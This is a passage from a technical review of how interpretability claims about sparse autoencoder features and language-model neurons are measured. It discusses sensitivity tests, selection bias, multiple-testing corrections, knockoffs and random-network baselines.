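A commenter on the post proposes weighting each token by its activation, as in the third row of the table, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* provides some recent support, though for neurons and not SAE features. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every input raised a large Qwen model's loss by only 2.9%. But the commenter accepts that weak activations matter when researchers want to explain a computation. Several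 weakly active features could together carry something that none of their labels describes.

How much a feature's weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Researchers can make a model talk about a bridge by setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and what the feature does at low strength then hardly matters. But if they shut a system down whenever its "code error" feature is active, weak activations on ordinary code will cause false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

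### Texts that should activate the feature

All of these figures cover only the tokens on which a feature is active, so they leave out tokens that fit the label but do not activate the feature. Tian and colleagues look for such failures in their test of reliability. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new passages modelled on 15 that activate it, without showing the model a label. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten new passages on which it is active. For example, if the passages are about watermelons and the feature is active on seven of the ten new ones, its sensitivity is 70%.

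The researchers applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but a high interpretability score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 20% or less. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. Part of the disagreement came from the interpretability scores, since most of the features they inspected with high sensitivity and a low score looked interpretable.

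Human judges assessed whether the language model had written poor imitations. They compared 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature with real passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples mixed in as a check. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". The features were therefore failing to activate on text that people would expect to activate them.

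One known cause is feature absorption. A dictionary may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer features, training can leave the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. Every passage that activates the mathematics feature would still be about mathematics, so the feature's label would look perfect. Absorption may also help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, which have more of these specialised features.

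About 6% of the high-scoring features fell below a sensitivity of 50%, but the researchers could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled at random. They excluded features that were active too rarely to provide 15 passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped being active when a passage was shortened. They acknowledge that these exclusions may favour simpler features. In smaller dictionaries, the same filters removed a third to a half of the features.

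The 1,347 high-scoring features are 65% of those that Tian and colleagues tested, but only 13% of the original sample. Also requiring a sensitivity above 50% would lower the 65% to 61%. The excluded features affect the estimate far more, since p for this dictionary is 13% if none of them is interpretable and 93% if all of them are. Both extremes are unlikely, but the test can't narrow the range because it leaves out rare features and features that need a long context.

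### What counts as interpretable

The "coff" feature in Llama is interpretable in the usual sense, because the short description "words containing the letters *coff*" predicts it well. The description also fits the feature's effect on the output. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". They still count the feature as evidence against SAEs, because the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of letters.

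Their standard is stricter than a score for predicting activity. The feature has to respond reliably to a human concept in the text, and changing the feature has to change that concept's role in the output. The "coff" feature fails this standard, whereas only its label fails when judged on prediction, and a better label would fix that. Studies that use a feature's existing label therefore mix the rate at which features have a simple meaning with the rate at which the explainer found it.

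Tian and colleagues ran into the second problem while designing their test. When they gave the language model an automated description as well as the example passages, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. The descriptions were sometimes too general.

Even when researchers agree on a standard, scores depend on how they carry out the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared the effects of SAE design and evaluation choices on four measures (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) in two language models. For every measure and both models, the evaluation choices together caused more variation in the scores than the SAE design did, so one paper may report a higher score than another without having a better SAE.

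Detection was the most stable of the four, while fuzzing was unreliable under all the conditions they tried. This weakens Paulo and colleagues' argument that fuzzing can serve as a less compute-intensive substitute for simulation because the two agree well.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the scores of individual features can change while average scores stay the same. The list of top-scoring features changed when they used a different text corpus or drew new examples from the same one. This instability is tolerable for an estimate of p, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out in an average. It is a much bigger problem for a paper that shows the 20 top-scoring features, since another draw of examples could have produced a different 20. Researchers can't detect the problem by checking whether the descriptions stay similar, because the scores can change even when the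 descriptions don't.

### How many neurons have one job

The largest recent disagreement over a rate is about neurons, which had served as the uninterpretable baseline for SAE features. Cammarata's figure for the share of interpretable neurons in GPT-2 XL rose from 1.7% in 2023, by that year's most generous measure, to about 70% of a random sample of 500 in 2026. The model has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the margin of error is only about 4 percentage points. The network hasn't changed, so the rise must come from the new tools and the new standard.

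Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, either its positive or its negative activations. Counting poles is reasonable because the two sides have opposite effects on the output, but it sets an easier target than counting whole neurons. A neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two successes. If the poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons.

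The figure also depends on other choices, which Cammarata lists in a long footnote. They include the threshold for ignoring weak activations and the decision about what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which can be counted as part of one thing or as separate, related things. For strong activations in the smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata considers a single score unimportant but included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

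Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job with an offshoot, because each step follows from the one before. Someone who knew only the final neuron could just as fairly say that it responds to a pair of letters and to home improvement. Cammarata advises treating a neuron's several meanings as a group that belongs together, but this makes many such neurons count as having a single meaning by definition.

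Looking harder for a common theme can reveal a real one. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that was active on "pr", on web addresses encoded in base64 and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found a specific theme, "pr" words, in both. The essay also uses this kind of search to reinterpret the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. But the search can also turn up themes that aren't there, so each theme still has to pass a test on new inputs.

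The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the essay good work that some readers overstated, and warns that it does not show an "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%". The two figures come from different models, tools and standards. The comparison within GPT-2 XL removes the difference in models but not the differences in tools and standards. Separating those two would require applying the 2023 standard to descriptions written with the 2026 tools.

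Tigges and colleagues, in the technical companion to the essay, ran a partial version of such a test. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation that produced them, and found that most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could also tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

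That is much stronger evidence than a judgement that a neuron seems to have one function, but random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for the *Titanic* doesn't activate on nearly all random passages, so even the vague description "ships" would be enough to pick out most of the passages that activate it. Passages about other ships would test whether the description is precise. In a more demanding test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are polysemantic.

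Shone and Dunlap changed the criterion in another way, by judging neurons mainly on what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, but it has one simple effect on the output, which is missing from an automated description of its activating text. Their finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is compatible with the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the newer finding is about what neurons add to the output and the older one is about what activates them.

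If Cammarata's figures hold up, selection bias can have little effect on averages over neurons. With p at 90%, the average over the interpretable poles would differ from the average over all poles by only a tenth of the gap between the interpretable poles' average and the rest's. Selection bias would be a bigger problem for a claim that something is absent. To show that no neuron in a model helps it to deceive people, a researcher has to account for the neurons that nobody understands, and even 3% of the neurons in a network the size of GPT-2 XL would be about 9,200.

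## Searching thousands of features for one that fits

Researchers often want to find one particular feature rather than describe the whole dictionary. Someone studying sarcasm might collect texts with and without it, then look for a feature that is active only on the sarcastic ones. A dictionary contains thousands of features, and some will pass this test by chance.

### Matches by luck

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, none of them related to sarcasm, and each has a 0.5% chance of seeming to match sarcasm on the examples the researcher reads. The expected number of matches is 16,384 × 0.005, or about 82. If the dictionary also contained 20 features that do respond to sarcasm, and all 20 seemed to match, the researcher would have about 102 candidates, 80% of which would be matches by chance.

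Reading more examples quickly reduces the number of features that match by chance. A feature that is active on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 256 chance of sorting eight texts correctly, so a dictionary of 16,384 such features would give 64 perfect matches on average. With 16 texts, the chance is 1 in 65,536 and the average falls to 0.25.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells a famous case of this error from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many places separately and did not correct for the number of tests.

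*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) includes a search through a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 3 4B. The author picked two features for each of several labels, such as "contradiction". Each feature had to be active on at least 5% of a label's prompts, which means at most five prompts, since there were only 85 in total. The author used the same 85 prompts to choose the features and to show how selective they were, and warns that a few surface patterns could produce the same result.

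Searching many features also makes partly real matches look better than they are. Suppose that 1,000 features each fit a concept on 70% of texts, and that a researcher scores them all on the same 100 texts. If their errors are independent, the best feature will score about 84% by luck, but about 70% on new texts. Scoring the features on 1,000 texts instead would shrink this gap from 14 points to about 5. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds it in rankings of language models, where scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. In one case, it estimates that luck added 0.9 percentage points to a top score.

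### Finding on one dataset, testing on another

The first precaution is to write down the concept and the test before looking at the features. Otherwise the researcher can change the concept from "sarcasm" to "irony" or "humour" after seeing what the best feature responds to. If ten concepts would have been acceptable, each feature has ten chances to match, and the 82 accidental matches could become as many as 820.

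The researcher then searches one set of texts and tests the matches on another. Each of the 82 accidental matches has a 0.5% chance of passing again, so on average only 0.4 of them survive, while features that do respond to sarcasm should mostly pass. The second score is also free of the winner's curse, because the new texts were not used to choose the feature. This protection holds only while the second set is kept out of the search. A researcher who changes the search after a disappointing result and tests again on the same texts is selecting on them too.

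*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies these rules to a model of particle-physics data. A feature associated with a concept on one set of events is only a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if the association holds on a separate set and against matched controls, and "causal" if changing the feature also affects a later part of the model that uses the information. The criteria are the same for every concept.

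Finally, the researcher should report how many features the search covered, so that readers can correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk by that number. To keep the risk of any accidental match among 16,384 features below 5%, each feature's p-value must be below 0.05 / 16,384, or about 3 in a million. The count should also include the layers, dictionaries and concepts that the researcher tried and abandoned.

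### Estimating the whole dictionary from a search

Researchers can also reweight the features from a search to estimate an average over the whole dictionary, as long as they know each feature's chance of entering the sample. If T is the property of interest, s_i is the chance for feature i, and the dictionary has N features, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ T_i / s_i

where the sum runs over the features in the sample. Suppose that a keyword search through 16,384 features returns 100. The researcher reads all 100, plus a random 1 in 100 of the remaining 16,284, which makes 163 more. Of the 100 search results, 90 are interpretable, and so are 65 of the 163. Pooling them gives 155 out of 263, or 59%. With the weights, each search result counts once and each of the others counts 100 times, for an estimate of 90 + 6,500 interpretable features, or 40% of the dictionary.

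Now suppose that the researcher found the 163 features by scrolling through the dictionary and stopping when something caught the eye. If interpretable features were no more likely than others to catch the eye, the 65 in the sample imply that they make up 40% of the unsearched part of the dictionary. If they were twice as likely, they make up only 25%, and if three times as likely, 18%. We can't tell from the sample which is right, because it doesn't include the features that the researcher scrolled past. Recording the rule for choosing features takes little effort at the time, and nobody can reconstruct it later.

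### Knockoffs

Holding back data leaves less for the search, and the Bonferroni correction discards many real matches along with the chance ones. In *Panning for Gold*, Candes, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed an alternative that allows some chance matches but limits their expected share among the selected features, known as the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies this method to SAE features that might carry information about whether a film review is positive.

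The method gives every feature a synthetic control, called a knockoff. The researcher records each feature's activations on all the reviews as a column of numbers, then generates a second column as its knockoff. The generator uses the activations but never the sentiment labels, so a knockoff contains no information about sentiment that the real features lack. The knockoffs must also have the same correlations as the originals, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Shuffling a feature's values would not achieve this. A useless feature can look useful because it is correlated with a useful one, but its shuffled copy would lose that correlation and be too weak a control.

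Next, the researcher fits a single model that predicts sentiment from all the features and all the knockoffs together. In the SAE study this is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. If β_j is the coefficient of feature j and β̃_j that of its knockoff, the difference in importance is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A feature with a coefficient of 0.9 and a knockoff at 0.1 has a W of 0.8. If a feature adds nothing to what the other features already reveal about sentiment, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a W of −t or lower therefore indicates how many useless features have a W of t or higher. The threshold τ is the smallest t for which

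(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the largest acceptable share of false finds. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. These invented counts show how the choice works:

| t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Estimated share of false finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 11 | 12/60 = 20% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 5 | 6/40 = 15% |
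| 0.3 | 30 | 2 | 3/30 = 10% |
| 0.4 | 22 | 1 | 2/22 = 9% |

With q at 10%, the threshold is 0.3 and the method selects 30 features. Because of the added 1, it can only select either no features or at least 10 at this q.

The SAE study, from November 2025, used layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, it kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more sentences than features. With q at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 features passed. The top-ranked feature was active on 74% of the sentences and the third-ranked on 5%, so both common and rare features can carry information about sentiment.

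The paper concludes that about 25% of highly active features carry real information about the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because a feature can also fail when its signal is weak or when another feature carries the same information. The paper also suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the guarantee only limits the average share of false features over many repetitions of the study. The share in any one list can be higher.

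Even the average depends on how good the knockoffs are. The study drew them from a normal distribution with roughly the same correlations as the features. The third-ranked feature is exactly zero on 95% of the sentences, and a normal distribution practically never produces an exact zero. That feature is therefore easy to distinguish from its knockoff, so the swap condition fails and the 10% is only approximate. A test on held-out reviews would be a useful check, but the paper reports only one accuracy, 77.4%, for the sentences used to fit the model.

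### What an association leaves open

Knockoffs, when they work, show that a feature is associated with the target. The SAE study acknowledges that they do not show whether the model uses the feature or what the feature means. One of the 129 features might respond to the word "not" or to exclamation marks, either of which could help predict whether a review is positive.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that associations alone do not in general determine the effect of changing a feature. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest association barely changed this probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example after seeing their main results, using a rule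 they disclose. Their broader evidence comes from prompts held out from the selection, where features chosen by their estimated effect on the output had larger effects when ablated than features chosen by correlation.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a feature associated with a word also affects the model's prediction of that word. It trained SAEs on two small Pythia models, paired each feature with the next word it was most associated with, and tested the pairs, using separate data for each step. A pair counted as supported if ablating the feature harmed the prediction of its word significantly more than other predictions. This was true for 45% of the most strongly associated features and 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The search therefore did far better than chance, but more than half of its best matches lacked this support, some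 perhaps because their effects were too small for the test to detect.

A label can also be wrong when the association is real and easy to replicate. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, searched dictionaries for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 set-ups. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the set-up. Many of the others responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". New reasoning texts would contain the same phrases, so repeating the original comparison on held-out text would have confirmed all of these features.

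For the features that remained after the insertion test, a language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning meant not to. It found counterexamples for all 248 features tested, and Ma and colleagues classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features. Their tests are strict, and the 45–90% figure includes small effects. The tests also repeat the problem of searching to some extent, because each feature's grade comes from whichever way of inserting words affected it most, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The results are strong evidence against labeling these features "reasoning", but they don't show that the model being studied has no internal representation of reasoning, which could be spread over many features.

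### Searching for hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are good for search when the researcher does not already have the concept in mind. They point out that the best-known failures of SAEs are on tasks where someone specifies a concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions basketball players or making a model talk about a given topic. Simpler methods do better on those tasks, but few other methods can produce a long list of precise concepts that nobody had thought of.

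Their main example is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Movva and colleagues train an SAE on texts such as news headlines, select the features that predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe those features. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the alternatives they tried.

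Peng and colleagues' defence against false finds is that anyone can test such a hypothesis afterwards. People or a language model can mark which headlines in a fresh set are about protests, and the researcher can compare the clicks without using the SAE. This tests the description itself, which neither knockoffs nor a held-out test of the feature can do. It also makes selection bias mostly harmless, because the claim is about headlines, so it doesn't matter whether the feature is typical of its dictionary. The defence is weaker for claims about the model, because those hypotheses are usually about the feature. A fresh test of such a claim can also repeat an old confusion, as it would have for the reasoning features.

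Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, shows how to do such a search while accounting for the number of tests. One application reanalyses an experiment in which some participants read an expert's explanation that pent-up demand after the pandemic was causing inflation. The next day, participants described the causes of inflation in their own words. Carlson ran 758 answers through a language model with an existing SAE, recorded which of 5,420 features were active in each answer, and tested whether reading the explanation had changed how often each feature appeared.

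Testing every feature at the usual 5% level would produce too many false finds. Carlson calculates that if 100 out of 10,000 features were truly affected and the tests found all of them, the tests would also flag 495 unaffected features, so 83% of the finds would be false. Carlson instead limits the chance of making k or more false finds to 5%. To set the threshold for k = 5, Carlson repeatedly multiplies each participant's deviations from the average by a random number, which removes any real effect but keeps the correlations between features. The threshold is the level that the fifth-largest result exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

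With k = 5, the method produced 162 findings, of which at least 158 are real with about 95% confidence. Allowing no false findings at the same confidence reduced the number to 106, and the Bonferroni correction reduced it to 97. One of the largest effects was on a feature described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending", which matched the main result of the original study, whose authors had coded the answers by hand.

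The search is sound because the SAE was trained on other data, the tests covered every usable feature, and the threshold accounts for all of those tests. Carlson also held back 15% of the answers to score the descriptions. A researcher can check the threshold by randomly assigning participants to fake groups and counting the features that pass, all of which must be false positives.

The descriptions are less well supported than the effects. Carlson counts a find as well interpreted if a language model, given the description, correctly predicts whether the feature is active in more than 75% of the held-out answers. If a feature is active in 10% of answers, a description that never applied would be correct for 90% of them. Carlson's charts show only well-interpreted finds, starting with the largest effects. In a second experiment, the strictest setting produced only three finds, one of which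 was the word "a" or "an" before "result", and none had a description good enough for the charts.

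## Comparing with random models and random dictionaries

A feature can match its description on new text and survive a correction for search, yet show nothing about what the model learned. For example, a feature that is active on every occurrence of "Stark" has a short, accurate description, but the word was already in the input. To find out what training contributed, researchers compare their features with those of a null model, in which the part that would normally be trained is random.

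### What a null model can show

If the features of a trained language model have an average interpretability score of 0.85 and those of a random network average 0.5, training probably explains the difference. If both average 0.85, the score is not evidence of learning. The trained model may still have learned a great deal, because two sets of features can get the same average for different reasons.

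*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the test of saliency maps on networks with reset weights. The test is based on the idea that a map that explains what the network learned should change when the weights do.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a comparison with a random baseline can depend on the test data. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, two common saliency methods highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A result no better than the random baseline can therefore mean that the test data were too simple to reveal a difference.

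Researchers studying SAEs can randomise either the language model or the dictionary. Randomising the model tests whether the features depend on what the model learned. Keeping the trained model and randomising the dictionary tests whether the SAE found better directions than arbitrary ones.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version was the network before any training. In the second, they replaced each trained weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

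They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise. The same word got a different vector each time it appeared, so the activations contained no consistent information about the text.

For each SAE, they drew 100 features at random and scored their descriptions by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control was close to 0.5. Scoring by detection gave similar results. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

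Nobody picked the features by hand, so selection by readers cannot explain the result. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many features are interpretable, but it doesn't show where their interpretability comes from.

The interpretability scores were also a poor guide to the quality of the SAE. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a small SAE with twice as many features as the activation space has dimensions and four active features per token. Their standard SAE had 64 times as many features as dimensions and 32 active per token. The small SAE reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores. Loss recovered, another common measure, does not help compare trained and random models, because a random network predicts badly with either the original or the reconstructed activations.

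### Features tied to single tokens

The individual features differ more than the averages do. In one random version of the largest model, the strongest examples for one feature contain Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The explainer described the feature as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, but in all three the active token is just "Stark". Another feature responds to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in "Christian leaders".

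The trained model has simple features too, including one for "Security" in the first layer. To compare the two kinds of network, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the strongest examples of a feature and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

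The entropy is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on "Stark", 1.5 bits if half falls on "development" and a quarter each on "growth" and "progress", and 4 bits if it is spread equally over 16 tokens.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features were active on all sorts of tokens, in no pattern that a description could capture. High entropy is therefore a sign of abstractness only if the description also predicts the feature's activity well.

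Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both activity spread over many tokens and an accurate description. In the random versions, features with higher entropy, meaning activity spread more widely over tokens, tended to have worse descriptions. This is the clearest difference Heap and colleagues found between the trained and random models, and it isn't visible in the average score.

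Entropy is still a rough measure of abstractness. A feature that is active on "the" only in mathematical prose depends on context, but its entropy is 0, the same as that of a feature active on every "the". The calculation also uses only the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so it misses any differences in weaker activity.

### The earlier test with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion from a random network in 2023. They made it by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. Many of the shuffled network's features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team found no interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer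 structure than the tokens alone would.

Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study as a case in which automated scores separated trained from random networks. But in an appendix to that study, the shuffled network's features had a higher median score than the trained model's on the automated test of activity, although human ratings favoured the trained model.

Single-token features explain the reversal. Bricken and colleagues counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled network had more of these features, and they responded more exclusively to their token, even at weak activations, which made them very easy to predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled network's features scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

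Some invented numbers show how the average can mislead:

| | Single-token features | Other features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 30% of features, scoring 0.90 | 70%, scoring 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled model | 70% of features, scoring 0.90 | 30%, scoring 0.40 | 0.75 |

The trained model scores at least as high in each group, but its average is lower because fewer of its features are trivial. The two studies are therefore compatible. In both, random networks produced many single-token features that raised the automated scores, and the trained model's advantage appeared only when researchers separated these features from the rest or looked at them directly.

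The human ratings are a less independent check than they seem, because part of the rubric gives points for a sensible effect on the model's output, and the shuffled network's features scored zero on that part. But the effect on the output is useful evidence by itself. Claude predicted which tokens a feature makes more likely with 74% accuracy for the trained model, but did no better than guessing for the shuffled one.

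SAE training uses no information about the output, so regularities in the text alone cannot produce that 74%. But the comparison is a weak test, because a random network's output is meaningless. It shows that the trained model uses these features sensibly, but not how much it depends on them.

### Why a random network has interpretable features

A random network does not remove the structure of its input. Suppose that the input vectors are x = Dz, where z is a list of concepts, mostly zeros, and each column of D is the direction for one concept. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

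Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse list z still generates the activations, but with new directions WD. An SAE can look for these directions much as it would for the originals. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in a small simulation Heap and colleagues found that the output of a random two-layer network still looked like a sparse mixture.

The network may also add some of the apparent structure. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input was a mixture of sparse features. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

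On the first explanation, an SAE trained on a random network can accurately describe the activations. A feature for "Stark" corresponds to real structure in them, but that structure came from the text, so it is a mistake to attribute it to the model's training.

This also suggests that the null model should do worse where the input reveals less about the feature. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Even a random network passes on a rare token such as "serendipitous". A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on how the pieces are arranged and is less likely to appear as a rare input.

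When the first version of the study appeared, several contributors to a 2025 online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that a language model can easily check whether a feature is active on one particular token, and that all three of the random network's sample features were of this kind. The same contributor had published a feature that tracks a token's position in the text, and predicted that no SAE trained on a random transformer would contain one. This suggests that looking for kinds of features that the null model lacks would be a better test than comparing averages.

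Heap and colleagues' conclusion is about the average score, which can be high even when the features reflect only simple properties of text. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions:

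- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when and how strongly each feature is active.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random projection of the activation. Training adjusts the threshold above which the feature is active, and its direction in the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which limits it to an angle of about 37 degrees.

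The main experiments used one layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 features at random from each SAE. A language model described each feature from up to 15 examples that strongly activated it. They scored each description by detection, using it to identify which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.87 according to the paper's summary, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 in the detailed results.

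The probing test measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. For each concept, it picks the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. The fully trained SAE reached 0.72 accuracy, and the best baseline reached 0.69. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of these matches will be due to chance, and a random dictionary of the same size has just as many features to choose from.

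The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another. For example, it might copy some values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model output that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. The best baseline scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72.

These comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no baseline kept up on all of them. The table gives the results for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest feature activations across a batch of tokens:

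| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact alone and fail only at the intended change. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At a later layer of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51, so its near-tie with the baselines there mainly shows that none of the methods worked.

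Korznikov and colleagues repeated the other measurements with three random seeds, in two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons. With so few seeds, a gap that isn't significant may still be real. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for most of these results, although many of the gaps are small when the dictionary's directions or activity patterns are random.

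### How much the frozen versions can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for the closest results on editing, and with a score of 0.88 it nearly tied on interpretability too. It also has the most freedom to learn. Suppose that r is a feature's random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and stays within the limit, yet its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore line up with a true feature about 30 times as closely as chance would suggest.

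Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any permitted direction exactly matching a given true feature is practically zero. Their calculation doesn't rule out a partial match like d, which might be enough for many tests.

They also tightened the limit to a cosine similarity of 0.95, which reduces the largest possible share of f from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So the results depend less on how far the directions can move than the objection implies, although 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical chance value.

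A frozen or soft-frozen decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn. Interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a high score could reflect a learned pattern of activity attached to a poor direction. Freezing the encoder removes most of this freedom, and only about 30% of features then scored above 0.7. This is a large drop from an average score of 0.90 and suggests that learning contributes to interpretability.

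However, 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 features is about 22,000, more than enough to fill a paper with convincing examples if only the best are published. The examples that Korznikov and colleagues show from their restricted SAEs include features described as words for kindness and positive traits, which would fit in among selected examples of normal features. Because the language model itself was trained, even an arbitrary direction in its activations can pick up something meaningful, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

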